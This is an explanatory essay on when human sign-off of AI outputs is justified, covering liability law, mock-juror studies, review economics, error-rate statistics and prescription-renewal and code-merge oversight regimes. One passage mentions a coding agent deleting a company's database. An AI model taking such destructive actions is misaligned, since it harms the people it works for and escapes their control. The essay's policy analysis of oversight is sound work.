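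The new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states must write them into national law by 9 December. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Until Austria passes its law, patients there generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company.

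A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault, including claims against organisations that use AI carelessly. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want it back, while a leading centre-right member considers the AI Act sufficient. Without the directive, a patient gets help proving a claim against the developer but no similar help against the hospital.

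### Faulty code and bad legal advice

A software engineer who approves faulty code is much less likely than a radiologist to face a lawsuit. Engineers usually have no professional licence to lose, and their employer normally answers for their mistakes. When a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, the company would have had to seek compensation mainly through its contracts with suppliers, which often limit what the suppliers must pay.

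The new Directive would not help a company in that position because it compensates only people. It also excludes property used exclusively for work, data used for professional purposes and purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by its agent.

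If faulty code injures someone, the manufacturer, large or small, can be liable whether or not an engineer read the code. Januschewsky, who builds software with Claude Code, argues that product liability matters more than the AI Act to small firms like his. Volunteers who share open-source code outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds their code into its product is liable for the defects.

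Bad legal advice usually costs the client money without injuring anyone. If a lawyer approves an AI's wrong calculation of a filing deadline, the client can sue the lawyer for malpractice, but must usually show that the lost case would have succeeded. Courts can also sanction lawyers for careless filings, but those sanctions don't generally compensate the client.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) offers little help to a client who gets the same advice directly from an AI. Its preamble states that information is not a product and that purely financial loss does not by itself create liability. So in the EU, liability is a stronger reason to require a lawyer's approval than a radiologist's. An injured patient can still make a claim against the software's manufacturer if no radiologist was involved, while a client without a lawyer may have only a contract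 with a chatbot company to rely on.

### How mock jurors judge the radiologist

Most malpractice claims settle out of court, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. In the largest radiology study, 652 people read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in the brain, and 682 read about one who missed a cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

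| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the case | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, but 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists who agreed with a wrong AI fared about as well as those with no AI, and the small differences could be due to chance. Those who rejected a correct warning fared much worse, which lead author Michael Bernstein calls an "AI penalty" in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

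Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient, especially in the brain bleed case. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise assume AI gets everything right. Participants may also have concluded that the bleed was hard to see, because an AI with a 1% error rate missed it too.

The same researchers later tested whether radiologists are blamed less if they also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 participants judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after.

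Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that the second reading takes extra time. In this story, it did not help the patient. Everett and colleagues found no clear gain in accuracy when clinicians gave their own view before seeing the AI's. Hospitals may therefore adopt double reading because it looks careful to a jury, even if it catches few extra errors.

Tacconelli and colleagues tested how people judge a physician who received AI advice and whose patient was harmed. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy dose made her worse, and rated the physician's decision from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). The dose was either standard or non-standard, and the physician had either followed the AI's recommendation or rejected it.

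| Dose the physician gave | 1,202 US adults | 248 German physicians | 1,358 German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The Americans rated physicians who followed the AI 0.42 points more favorably, whichever dose they gave. The Germans' ratings differed in the same direction, though some of the differences could be due to chance. The American results replicate those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). The new responses date from 2023 and 2024, and people's views of AI may have changed since.

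Some people blame the AI itself, but a court can't make an AI pay. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault in cases such as a data loss and a harmful weight-loss plan. At first, 36% gave some of it to the AI. When the researchers no longer allowed this, some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of these judgments, depending on the counting method. They suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care, so that this shift is less likely to leave victims unpaid.

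None of these experiments reproduced a full trial, with weeks of evidence and a jury that has to agree. But they consistently suggest that a person who makes a mistake faces less legal risk if they agreed with the AI than if they disagreed with it.

### The reviewer's dilemma

That leaves the reviewer with an awkward choice:

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | The patient gets the right care | The patient may be harmed, and the AI is little defence |
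| Reviewer overrides | The patient may be harmed, and the AI's advice is evidence against the reviewer | The patient avoids harm, but perhaps nobody notices |

The endocrinologist in Toro-Tobon's thyroid example faces this choice, because overriding the AI's flag risks a claim for delayed diagnosis. A lawsuit over a missed cancer can be ruinous, while one over an unnecessary biopsy is usually minor, so fear of liability probably leads to extra biopsies. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, told Penn State that patients then endure the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests, which everyone pays for.

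Overriding an AI is legally riskier for a doctor when its findings are kept on record. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images, where a patient's lawyer could presumably find them. In interviews for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), one physician described liability for a prescription as "still 100% on me", and another worried about the legal effect of recording whether they had accepted or rejected the AI's advice.

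### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Blaming this person protects the system and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

A common example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept misclassifying her, and warned the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Uber faced no criminal charge and, as Htin notes, settled with the victim's family.

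The Uber case is an imperfect example because the driver was allegedly watching a video and could have braked at any time. But Uber had asked her to stay alert for long stretches with nothing to do, which people do badly. A radiologist who has 20 seconds per scan and no control over the schedule would be a clearer example.

Chiodo and colleagues, a group led from Cambridge, argue that it gets harder to assign responsibility as the person's role becomes more useful. They model the AI as a program that can pause to ask a person a question:

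- In *trivial monitoring*, the person can only let the program continue or stop it.
- In *endpoint action*, the program asks one question at the end, and the person's answer is the result.
- In *involved interaction*, it can ask any number of questions, and each answer can change what it does next.

A person who works with the AI throughout a task (involved interaction) has more chances to notice and correct a problem. But 20 yes-or-no answers allow about a million paths, so it may be impossible to tell afterwards whether the person or the program caused a bad result. When a person only acts on the finished output (endpoint action), everyone can see who made the final decision, but that person may not understand how the AI produced it. By this reasoning, a reviewer at the endpoint may be the easiest to blame but among the least able to prevent the error.

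Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, which seems too strong. Courts already divide blame among members of a surgical team without reconstructing every exchange. Chiodo and colleagues themselves suggest a way to do this, based on a 2006 British ruling about workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. The workers had breathed asbestos at several jobs and could not prove which employer's fibres had made them ill, so each employer paid in proportion to the exposure it had caused.

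Parliament changed that rule for mesothelioma within months, letting a worker recover full compensation from any one of the employers. This protects victims better when one employer has gone bankrupt, and it would also better protect a patient if the start-up that supplied the AI had failed.

### The case for a liable reviewer

A professional who could lose a lawsuit or a licence has reason to open the scan before approving the report. A patient can also identify the professional easily, and the professional is usually insured and subject to local courts, while the AI's developer may be abroad or bankrupt. Ending reviewers' liability altogether would protect those who approve reports unread as well as those who had no real chance of catching the error.

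But liability makes people careful only about what they can control. A radiologist can take longer over a scan but can't see a tumour that doesn't show up on it or retrain the AI that missed it. Htin applies the principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For many errors, that is the developer, who can fix the software for every hospital at once.

Htin still prefers negligence to liability without fault, which he fears would discourage innovation and could severely hinder open-source development. The EU's Directive partly addresses this concern by exempting non-commercial open-source software. It also lets a developer avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

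The fairest arrangement probably keeps reviewers liable for carelessness they could have avoided and makes developers liable for defects. The EU will soon have roughly this combination for injuries. This arrangement does not require anyone to approve each case, because a hospital can be negligent in how it uses an AI even if no radiologist reads the scans.

### Paying victims without a reviewer

| Substitute | Where it exists | Main weakness |
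|---|---|---|
| Developer liability | The EU, without proof of fault, for new products | An error may not be a defect, and financial losses don't count |
| Compulsory insurance | Self-driving cars in Britain; Utah's prescription trials, unless the company sets aside its own funds | Insurers may refuse to cover the AI |
| Compensation fund | Drugs or vaccines in some countries, but apparently not AI | Developers have less reason to improve their products if everyone pays the same |
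| Licensing the AI | Partly, through authorisation of medical devices | A licence doesn't pay anyone |

Compulsory insurance can spare the victim an argument over who was at fault. Under a British law from 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the people the car injures and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. EU law requires medical device makers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the device's risk and the company's size.

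A fund could pay patients harmed by an AI that wasn't defective, such as those whose tumours were among the 5% it was expected to miss. Some EU countries already compensate people harmed by drugs that had no defect. The Directive separately lets countries compensate victims of defective products when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent, preferably without using public money. Each developer's contribution to the fund could rise with its record of harm, which would keep some pressure on developers to improve.

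Licensing an AI can replace the threat of professional discipline, but it can't by itself compensate people who are harmed. A regulator could suspend an AI that makes too many errors, much as a medical board suspends a physician, and the suspension would protect every patient at once. But an AI can't own anything or be sued, so the licence would have to make a company answerable and require it to hold insurance.

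Some insurers are reducing their cover for AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general business liability policies. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) warns insurance brokers that the new product liability law may leave gaps in their clients' existing cover. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that a company's promise to pay is credible only up to the money it has access to, so withdrawing insurance makes such promises less useful. Bauer runs a compliance firm, and his model of how far this could go has not been tested in a real market.

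Insurers that do offer cover could help show whether a human check is worthwhile. Htin expects them to collect data on AI failures and use it to set premiums. Suppose an insurer would charge a hospital €50,000 a year less if a radiologist checked every scan the AI cleared. If the checks cost €300,000 a year, avoiding claims alone would not justify them. The hospital might still want the checks to protect patients who would otherwise be harmed but never sue, since their injuries don't affect the premium.

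## How should each justification change as AI improves?

Better AI weakens the capability justification for human sign-off, and once AI is accurate enough, a reviewer adds more errors than they fix. It weakens the liability justification much less, because an injured person needs compensation however rare such injuries become. The legitimacy justification barely depends on accuracy, but the better AI gets, the more we give up by insisting on a person.

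### The point where review stops helping

Let *a* be the AI's error rate, *d* the reviewer's correction rate and *f* their wrongful override rate. The error rate after review is then:

*a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

The first part is the errors the reviewer missed, and the second is the errors they introduced. Review reduces errors only if the total is below *a*, which works out as:

*a* > *f* / (*d* + *f*)

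As an illustration, suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct outputs. The break-even error rate is 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8%. For every 1,000 outputs:

| AI's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| 3.8% | 38 | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

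The reviewer is equally good in every row, but Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm. If all errors do equal harm, the reviewer in the bottom row fails that standard.

The break-even point depends heavily on the reviewer. A reviewer who wrongly overrides only 1 in 1,000 correct outputs and still corrects half the errors reduces errors overall until the AI's error rate falls to 0.2%. Someone checking whether a cited case exists might be that accurate, because a database gives a definite answer, but a radiologist judging a faint shadow probably can't be.

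As the AI improves, reviewers also tend to look less carefully because they rarely see an error, and the errors that remain may be harder to spot. If the correction rate in the example fell from 50% to 20%, the break-even point would rise to 9.1%. Growing trust in the AI could also make reviewers override it less often. In the extreme case, a reviewer who approves everything costs money without adding or removing any errors.

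Some errors do far more harm than others. Let *H* be the harm from an AI error that takes effect, *h* the harm from a wrongful override, and *c* the cost of reviewing one case. Review is then worthwhile only if:

*a* > (*fh* + *c*) / (*dH* + *fh*)

Suppose an AI error costs €10,000, a wrongful override costs €1,000 and a review costs €20. With the original reviewer, the break-even AI error rate falls from 3.8% to 0.8%, or to 0.4% if reviews are free. A hospital can therefore have good reason to keep a reviewer who increases the total number of errors, if the errors they add are much less serious than the ones they correct.

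The evaluation of the skin cancer software DERM gives a real ratio to think about. Among the discharges that second readers overturned, 7 patients had cancer and 747 did not. Even if the readers worked for free, the second read would be worthwhile only if catching one of those cancers prevented about 107 times as much harm as one unnecessary follow-up caused. That is plausible for a melanoma but doubtful for the slow-growing cancers that made up most of the seven. (Some of the 747 may have needed treatment for something else, which would make the second read look better.)

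Human review can stay useful for longer if an AI's confidence scores help identify its likely errors. Suppose the AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, and 8 of them fall among the 100 cases where its confidence is lowest. If the original reviewer checked only those 100 cases, they would correct 4 errors and add about 2, leaving about 8 across all 1,000 cases. Reviewing every case would leave about 25.

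### How many error-free cases are enough?

Suppose physicians check 250 of an AI's prescription renewals and find no errors. The AI's true error rate could still be 1.2%, because at that rate it would get through 250 cases without an error about 5% of the time. Statisticians call 1.2% the *95% upper bound* on the error rate. For *n* error-free cases, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

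| Cases without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The number of cases a regulator should ask for depends on the break-even point. In the first example, 250 error-free cases give a bound of 1.2%, well below the break-even point of 3.8%, so they would be enough to drop the reviewer. With unequal harms and a break-even point of 0.8%, about 375 would be needed. The more harm an AI error does compared with a wrongful override, the more cases are needed.

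The bounds also assume that the physicians notice every error. If they notice only half, the true error rate could still be about 2.4% even if they found no errors in 250 cases.

Real trials usually allow a few failures. For Legion Health's trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set pass marks of more than 98% agreement over 250 requests and then more than 99% over 1,000. The company can pass the first stage with four disagreements, when the true disagreement rate could be as high as 3.6%, and the second with nine, when it could be as high as 1.6%. These rates may be acceptable, since some disagreements are trivial, but they are much higher than a reader would expect from "99%".

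Doctronic's trial requires 250 reviewed cases in each drug class (JD Supra, *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*), so collecting the evidence is slow.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), written by a physician, reports figures that Doctronic gave the state. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. At that pace, completing 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes would take nearly three years, even if the renewals were spread evenly across the classes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed a 12-month agreement that can be extended once, by up to 12 months. The most popular drugs could qualify in time, but the trial may well end before the rarer ones have had enough review.

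The AI has also had some failures so far. Both reviewing physicians disagreed with it over safety in 13 renewals. If those were among the roughly 600 the AI completed, the rate is a little over 2%. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's data for the state, and their review should show how serious the 13 cases were.

### Agreement with physicians is not the same as health

Physicians can agree with an AI and still be wrong, especially if they have only the information it has. Patients taking levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on Doctronic's list, need blood tests to use it safely. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article that Nonalgorithmic quotes, Jaiswal and colleagues note that public documents don't show that the system can access a patient's test results, and that its rules can't escalate a case based on data it doesn't have.

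About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases, "once safety is further established". Utah can reasonably wait to measure savings or convenience, but harm to patients is also an outcome, and the state could start allowing renewals without prior review before it knows much about that harm.

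England's plan for DERM is better in this respect. In its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*, NICE asks for data on biopsies, discharges and time to diagnosis, including when the software works autonomously. Utah could similarly compare hospital admissions among Doctronic's patients with admissions among people who renewed the same drugs through a doctor.

Detecting rare harms would still require a large comparison. Suppose 1 in 2,000 ordinary renewals leads to a serious injury, and the AI doubles that to 1 in 1,000. A trial of 1,250 AI renewals would have a 29% chance of including no such injuries, so a report of "no adverse events" would be weak evidence that the AI was as safe as a doctor.

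### Evidence goes out of date

An AI can change faster than anyone can test it. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026), the lawyer James Hennessy points out that an AI agent approved in January may work quite differently by July. Suppose a company has 1,000 error-free cases with its old model and 50 with its new one. Based on those 50 cases alone, the 95% upper bound on the new model's error rate is 5.8%. The old cases are relevant only to the extent that the two models behave alike. Newer models have sometimes done worse. For example, a later version of ChatGPT invented more citations than an earlier one.

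A partial remedy is to run the new model on the old cases, whose answers people have already checked, which could take hours instead of months. But a company that tuned its model on those cases would get misleadingly good results, so a regulator should keep some of them secret. Also, a renewal AI chooses its own follow-up questions, and old transcripts don't contain patients' answers to new ones.

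Patients change too. An expert in the same article notes that emergency room patients after the COVID-19 pandemic differed from those before it. An AI can also perform well on average but serve one group badly. If 20 of 1,250 patients belong to a minority group and the AI makes no errors with them, the upper bound on its error rate for that group is still 14%.

How well we know a cancer test's sensitivity depends on how many patients with cancer it was tested on, not on the total number of patients. If a group of 2,000 patients includes only 10 with cancer and the AI finds all 10, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 74%. This is a good reason for the NHS to keep the second read for patients with black or brown skin, even though DERM has done well with them so far.

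### What ends prior review, and what brings it back

Organisations that have dropped prior review, or plan to, use very different tests:

| System | What ends prior review | What can bring a person back |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic in Utah | 250 reviewed cases in a drug group, plus the state's approval | The state changes or cancels the trial |
| Legion Health in Utah | More than 98% agreement over 250 requests | In a single case, warning signs such as suicidality or pregnancy |
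| DERM in the NHS | "Local confidence" at the hospital | Problems that monitoring reveals |
| RADAR at Meta | For an AI runbook, 60 days without an incident, few reverts and few rejections | An incident, which blocks the runbook |
| The Claude Code team at Anthropic | The AI catches every known issue in certain files | A rise in reverts or incidents |

Legion has the clearest pass mark. Doctronic has none, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says only that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving on. This lets officials use their judgement, but also exposes them to pressure from a company that wants to expand.

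NHS England's test is even vaguer, and it concerns how well a hospital has introduced DERM more than how accurate the software is. Skin Analytics, which makes DERM, argues that its accuracy is already settled because an independent body assessed the device and reviews its safety reports. That is a fair point about the software in general, but it doesn't show whether a particular hospital's staff take good enough photographs.

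Meta has the best rule for restoring human review. If a runbook of AI instructions causes an incident, it loses its permission to merge unread code, without debate. Adams and colleagues add that Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that touch sensitive areas. Sixty days without an incident is stronger evidence of safety for a runbook that merges more changes. At 10 changes a day, a runbook will have merged 600, which gives an upper bound of 0.5% on its incident rate. At 2,000 a day, it will have merged 120,000, and the bound falls to 0.0025%.

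The Claude Code team relies more on judgement. In *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), Fung, the team's engineering director, says the right balance between trusting and verifying will keep changing as models improve. Fung recommends that engineering leaders track how fast new staff become useful, how fast code changes merge and how many of those changes involve Claude. None of these measures would show that the AI had started missing more bugs, so a company following this advice would also need to track reverts and incidents.

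Hospitals can't simply adopt Meta's 60 days, because a missed cancer may take much longer to discover. They have to look for errors by checking a sample, and rare errors take a long time to show up in small samples. In the last phase of Doctronic's trial, physicians may review as few as 5% of renewals. If the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and gets 1 in 500 wrong, a 5% sample has about a 10% chance of including an error each month. A sudden failure would be easier to catch. If an update raised the error rate to 2%, the monthly chance would rise to about two in three.

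### Someone still has to answer for the rare mistake

Suppose an AI renews a million prescriptions and injures 1 patient in 10,000, and each injury costs $50,000 on average. That makes 100 injured patients and $5 million in harm. If the AI becomes ten times safer, those figures fall to 10 patients and $500,000, but someone still has to compensate each of the 10, and a regulator may still need someone to discipline.

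Greater accuracy makes it easier for the company to take on liability. In the example, the expected harm falls from $5 per renewal to 50 cents. Doctronic charges patients $4, so a company with its prices couldn't cover $5 of harm from its fees but could easily cover 50 cents. As AI improves, the law can reasonably move liability away from individual reviewers and towards companies, which also have more power to prevent the errors.

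That transfer doesn't happen automatically. Jaiswal and colleagues observe that when a physician wrongly renews a drug, the patient knows whom to blame, and that person has a licence and an insurer. With an automated renewal, responsibility could fall on the developer, a physician who reviewed earlier cases, the state, the pharmacy or the patient who accepted the terms of service. A patient who must choose among four possible defendants, and who may also be blamed, could be worse off than one with a single obvious defendant.

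Doctronic's agreement exempts the AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record for each patient and make it available to the patient. The company promises to log every decision, so the evidence should exist, but an injured patient might have to sue to see it.

Liability should therefore stop justifying sign-off once someone else is clearly answerable, insured and subject to discipline. Whether a state meets this test doesn't depend on how often the AI makes mistakes. Utah partly meets it, because Doctronic has something to lose. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, the state's promise not to enforce certain conduct rules against the company holds only if it keeps to the safety and privacy terms of its contract.

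Radiologists don't seem to feel that better AI has solved the problem of liability. *In the Loop, On the Loop, Off the Loop* (Hughes, 2026) cites a survey by the medical technology company Philips in which two-thirds of radiologists named it as a top worry.

### Does accuracy matter to legitimacy?

If a defendant is entitled to a human judge, that entitlement remains even when an AI is right more often. Greater accuracy only addresses the objection of people who prefer a human because they expect a more accurate decision, as many participants in the experiments on AI judges did.

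Accuracy also matters to the legitimacy argument, because the more accurate AI becomes, the more avoidable errors result from keeping human decision-makers. Suppose judges reach the wrong verdict in 5% of cases and an AI does so in 4%. Keeping the judges means one extra wrong verdict per 100 cases, which many people would accept for the sake of a human decision. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.5%, keeping the judges would mean four or five extra wrong verdicts per 100 cases, some of which would send innocent people to prison. A person could still prefer human judges, but they would need a much stronger reason.

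*Consent* can be enough if the person has a decent alternative. Doctronic's patients must agree to take part and can ask for a physician at any time. The company's proposal to the state also listed video visits with a physician at $39. The $4 renewal is a real choice for someone who can afford that visit, but less so for someone who can't and has no doctor nearby. According to the same proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. But banning the AI wouldn't give that person a doctor, so their lack of alternatives is a better reason to make the AI safe than to forbid it.

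An *appeal* to a person works best if the first decision is easy to reverse, such as the wrongful removal of a social media post, and people know how to challenge it. An appeal can't give back a month spent in jail, and most patients never appeal when an insurer refuses to pay. In those cases, a right of appeal mainly helps people with the time and confidence to use it.

A rubber stamp doesn't satisfy the legitimacy ground, which is that a person should consider the case. A signature from someone who hasn't considered it also misleads the people affected.

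As AI improves, it will become harder to tell whether judges are paying attention when they sign off on its work. A judge who agrees with a poor AI 99% of the time is obviously not paying attention, but with an excellent AI, a judge could reach the same rate by reading every page or none. A court that cares about legitimacy would have to look at how judges work, for example whether they write down their own reasons before they see the AI's.

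### Why better AI may need more checking

Companies usually also give a better AI longer tasks. If an AI makes an error in 1% of steps and handles tasks of 10 steps, about 10% of its tasks will contain an error. If a new model makes errors in only 0.1% of steps but handles tasks of 200 steps, 18% of its tasks will contain one. The person who receives the finished work will see errors nearly twice as often, even though the new model is ten times more reliable per step.

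Radiology is moving in this direction. Hughes describes prototypes of an agent that notices a lump on a lung scan, compares the scan with earlier ones, drafts a recommendation, asks the radiologist to sign off and books the follow-up. A mistake in comparing the scans could carry through to the booking, and the radiologist would still see a tidy recommendation.

The remaining errors may also be subtler. Managed Healthcare Executive gives the example of an algorithm that recommends fluids and an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis. The advice may be right for most patients, but it could kill one whose kidneys have failed. A clinician who has seen the advice work 200 times may not check for kidney failure.

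Success also encourages companies to use AI for riskier work. Doctronic left injectable drugs off its first list for safety reasons, but it told Fierce Healthcare that it hopes to add some, including weight-loss and diabetes drugs, once the system has proved safe. In the formula with unequal harms, a larger *H* lowers the break-even point, so an error rate low enough to justify dropping review for one drug may be too high for a drug with a larger *H*.

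Skilled reviewers may become scarcer as AI improves. At Meta, the share of code changes that people review within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have had thousands of changes waiting. In radiology, Hughes reports that ChestLink clears 40–80% of chest X-rays at the sites that use it. Suppose 700 of 1,000 X-rays are normal and the AI clears 600 of those 700. The share of abnormal X-rays in the radiologist's queue rises from 30% to 75%. Seeing disease more often may keep the radiologist alert, but the work becomes more tiring and trainees see far fewer healthy chests.

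These are good reasons to keep checking a model's work even when its average accuracy is high, but weaker reasons to have a person approve every output. An error that is too subtle for the AI may be too subtle for the reviewer too, and a lower correction rate makes human review less useful. Sometimes it is better to split a 200-step task into smaller ones, or to make the AI look up the patient's kidney tests before it recommends anything.

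### Expiry dates, stages and permanent roles

*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that advocates of AI prescribing want to permanently update century-old laws, which let only licensed professionals prescribe, to cover chatbots as well. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts don't oppose this, but want AI to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who train and take tests for years before getting a licence.

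A licence for an AI would need to work differently from a doctor's, because a company can replace its model overnight, while a doctor changes little from one month to the next. The licence should therefore cover a particular version and a particular list of tasks, and a substantial update should trigger a new test.

An *expiry date*, or sunset clause, is a simpler safeguard. Utah put one on Doctronic's exemption. When the agreement ends, the ordinary rules apply again unless the state acts, so the company has to show that the trial worked. Similarly, NICE allows the NHS to use DERM only for a set period and only while the NHS collects the evidence. Meta's 60-day record is in effect an expiry date that moves forward every day.

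A government could instead put the expiry date on the sign-off rule, so that human review lapses unless someone shows that it still helps. Fung's team does this informally. She observes that obsolete processes rarely disappear by themselves, and her engineers have explicit permission to question and end them. Letting review lapse by default suits code that a team can revert in minutes. It would be reckless for prescriptions, because physicians' review could end just because a busy legislature didn't vote to renew it.

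An expiry date makes the most sense for sign-off rules that rest on AI's capability, because new test results can show whether to renew them. It makes less sense for rules that rest on liability or legitimacy, because better models won't show who should pay an injured patient or whether a defendant deserves a human judge.

*Staged autonomy* lets the human role shrink one task at a time. Hughes describes three stages in radiology. The radiologist first reviews every output, then supervises the system and steps in when its performance slips, and finally lets the AI handle some low-risk cases alone. Philips compares the radiologist's new role to that of a senior doctor who supervises trainees without repeating all their work. The comparison is helpful but understates the risk, because a faulty AI update can cause the same mistake in every hospital at once, whereas trainees' mistakes vary.

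Others want some human roles to be permanent. The Utah Medical Licensing Board defends physicians' authorisation of renewals and wants people with medical backgrounds to review every such proposal before a programme starts. The second demand is easier to support indefinitely, because deciding which errors are dangerous enough to stop a trial takes medical knowledge, even if approving one more routine renewal does not. Perrone reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the Utah programme is a doctor.

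Basile Njei of the Yale School of Medicine wants a human "orchestrator" who understands the work of a team of AI agents, makes the final decision and takes responsibility for it. He also suggests using independent "verifier agents" to test the clinical models continually, and retraining almost everybody every six months. But he accepts that a result doesn't need an explanation if it keeps holding up in different groups of patients. An orchestrator who relies on such results is trusting the test data, much as a regulator does, and can't claim to understand each decision. They might manage to think about every case if there were 10 a day, but with 10,000 they would be responsible for decisions they had never looked at.

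Fung lists fewer human roles that look permanent. She still wants people to review security-sensitive code and judge whether a product is any good, but says these needs may change with the next model. She also always wants a lawyer involved in deciding how much legal risk to accept. This role is the least likely to disappear, because even if an AI could estimate the chance of a lawsuit perfectly, the company would still have to decide whether to accept the risk.
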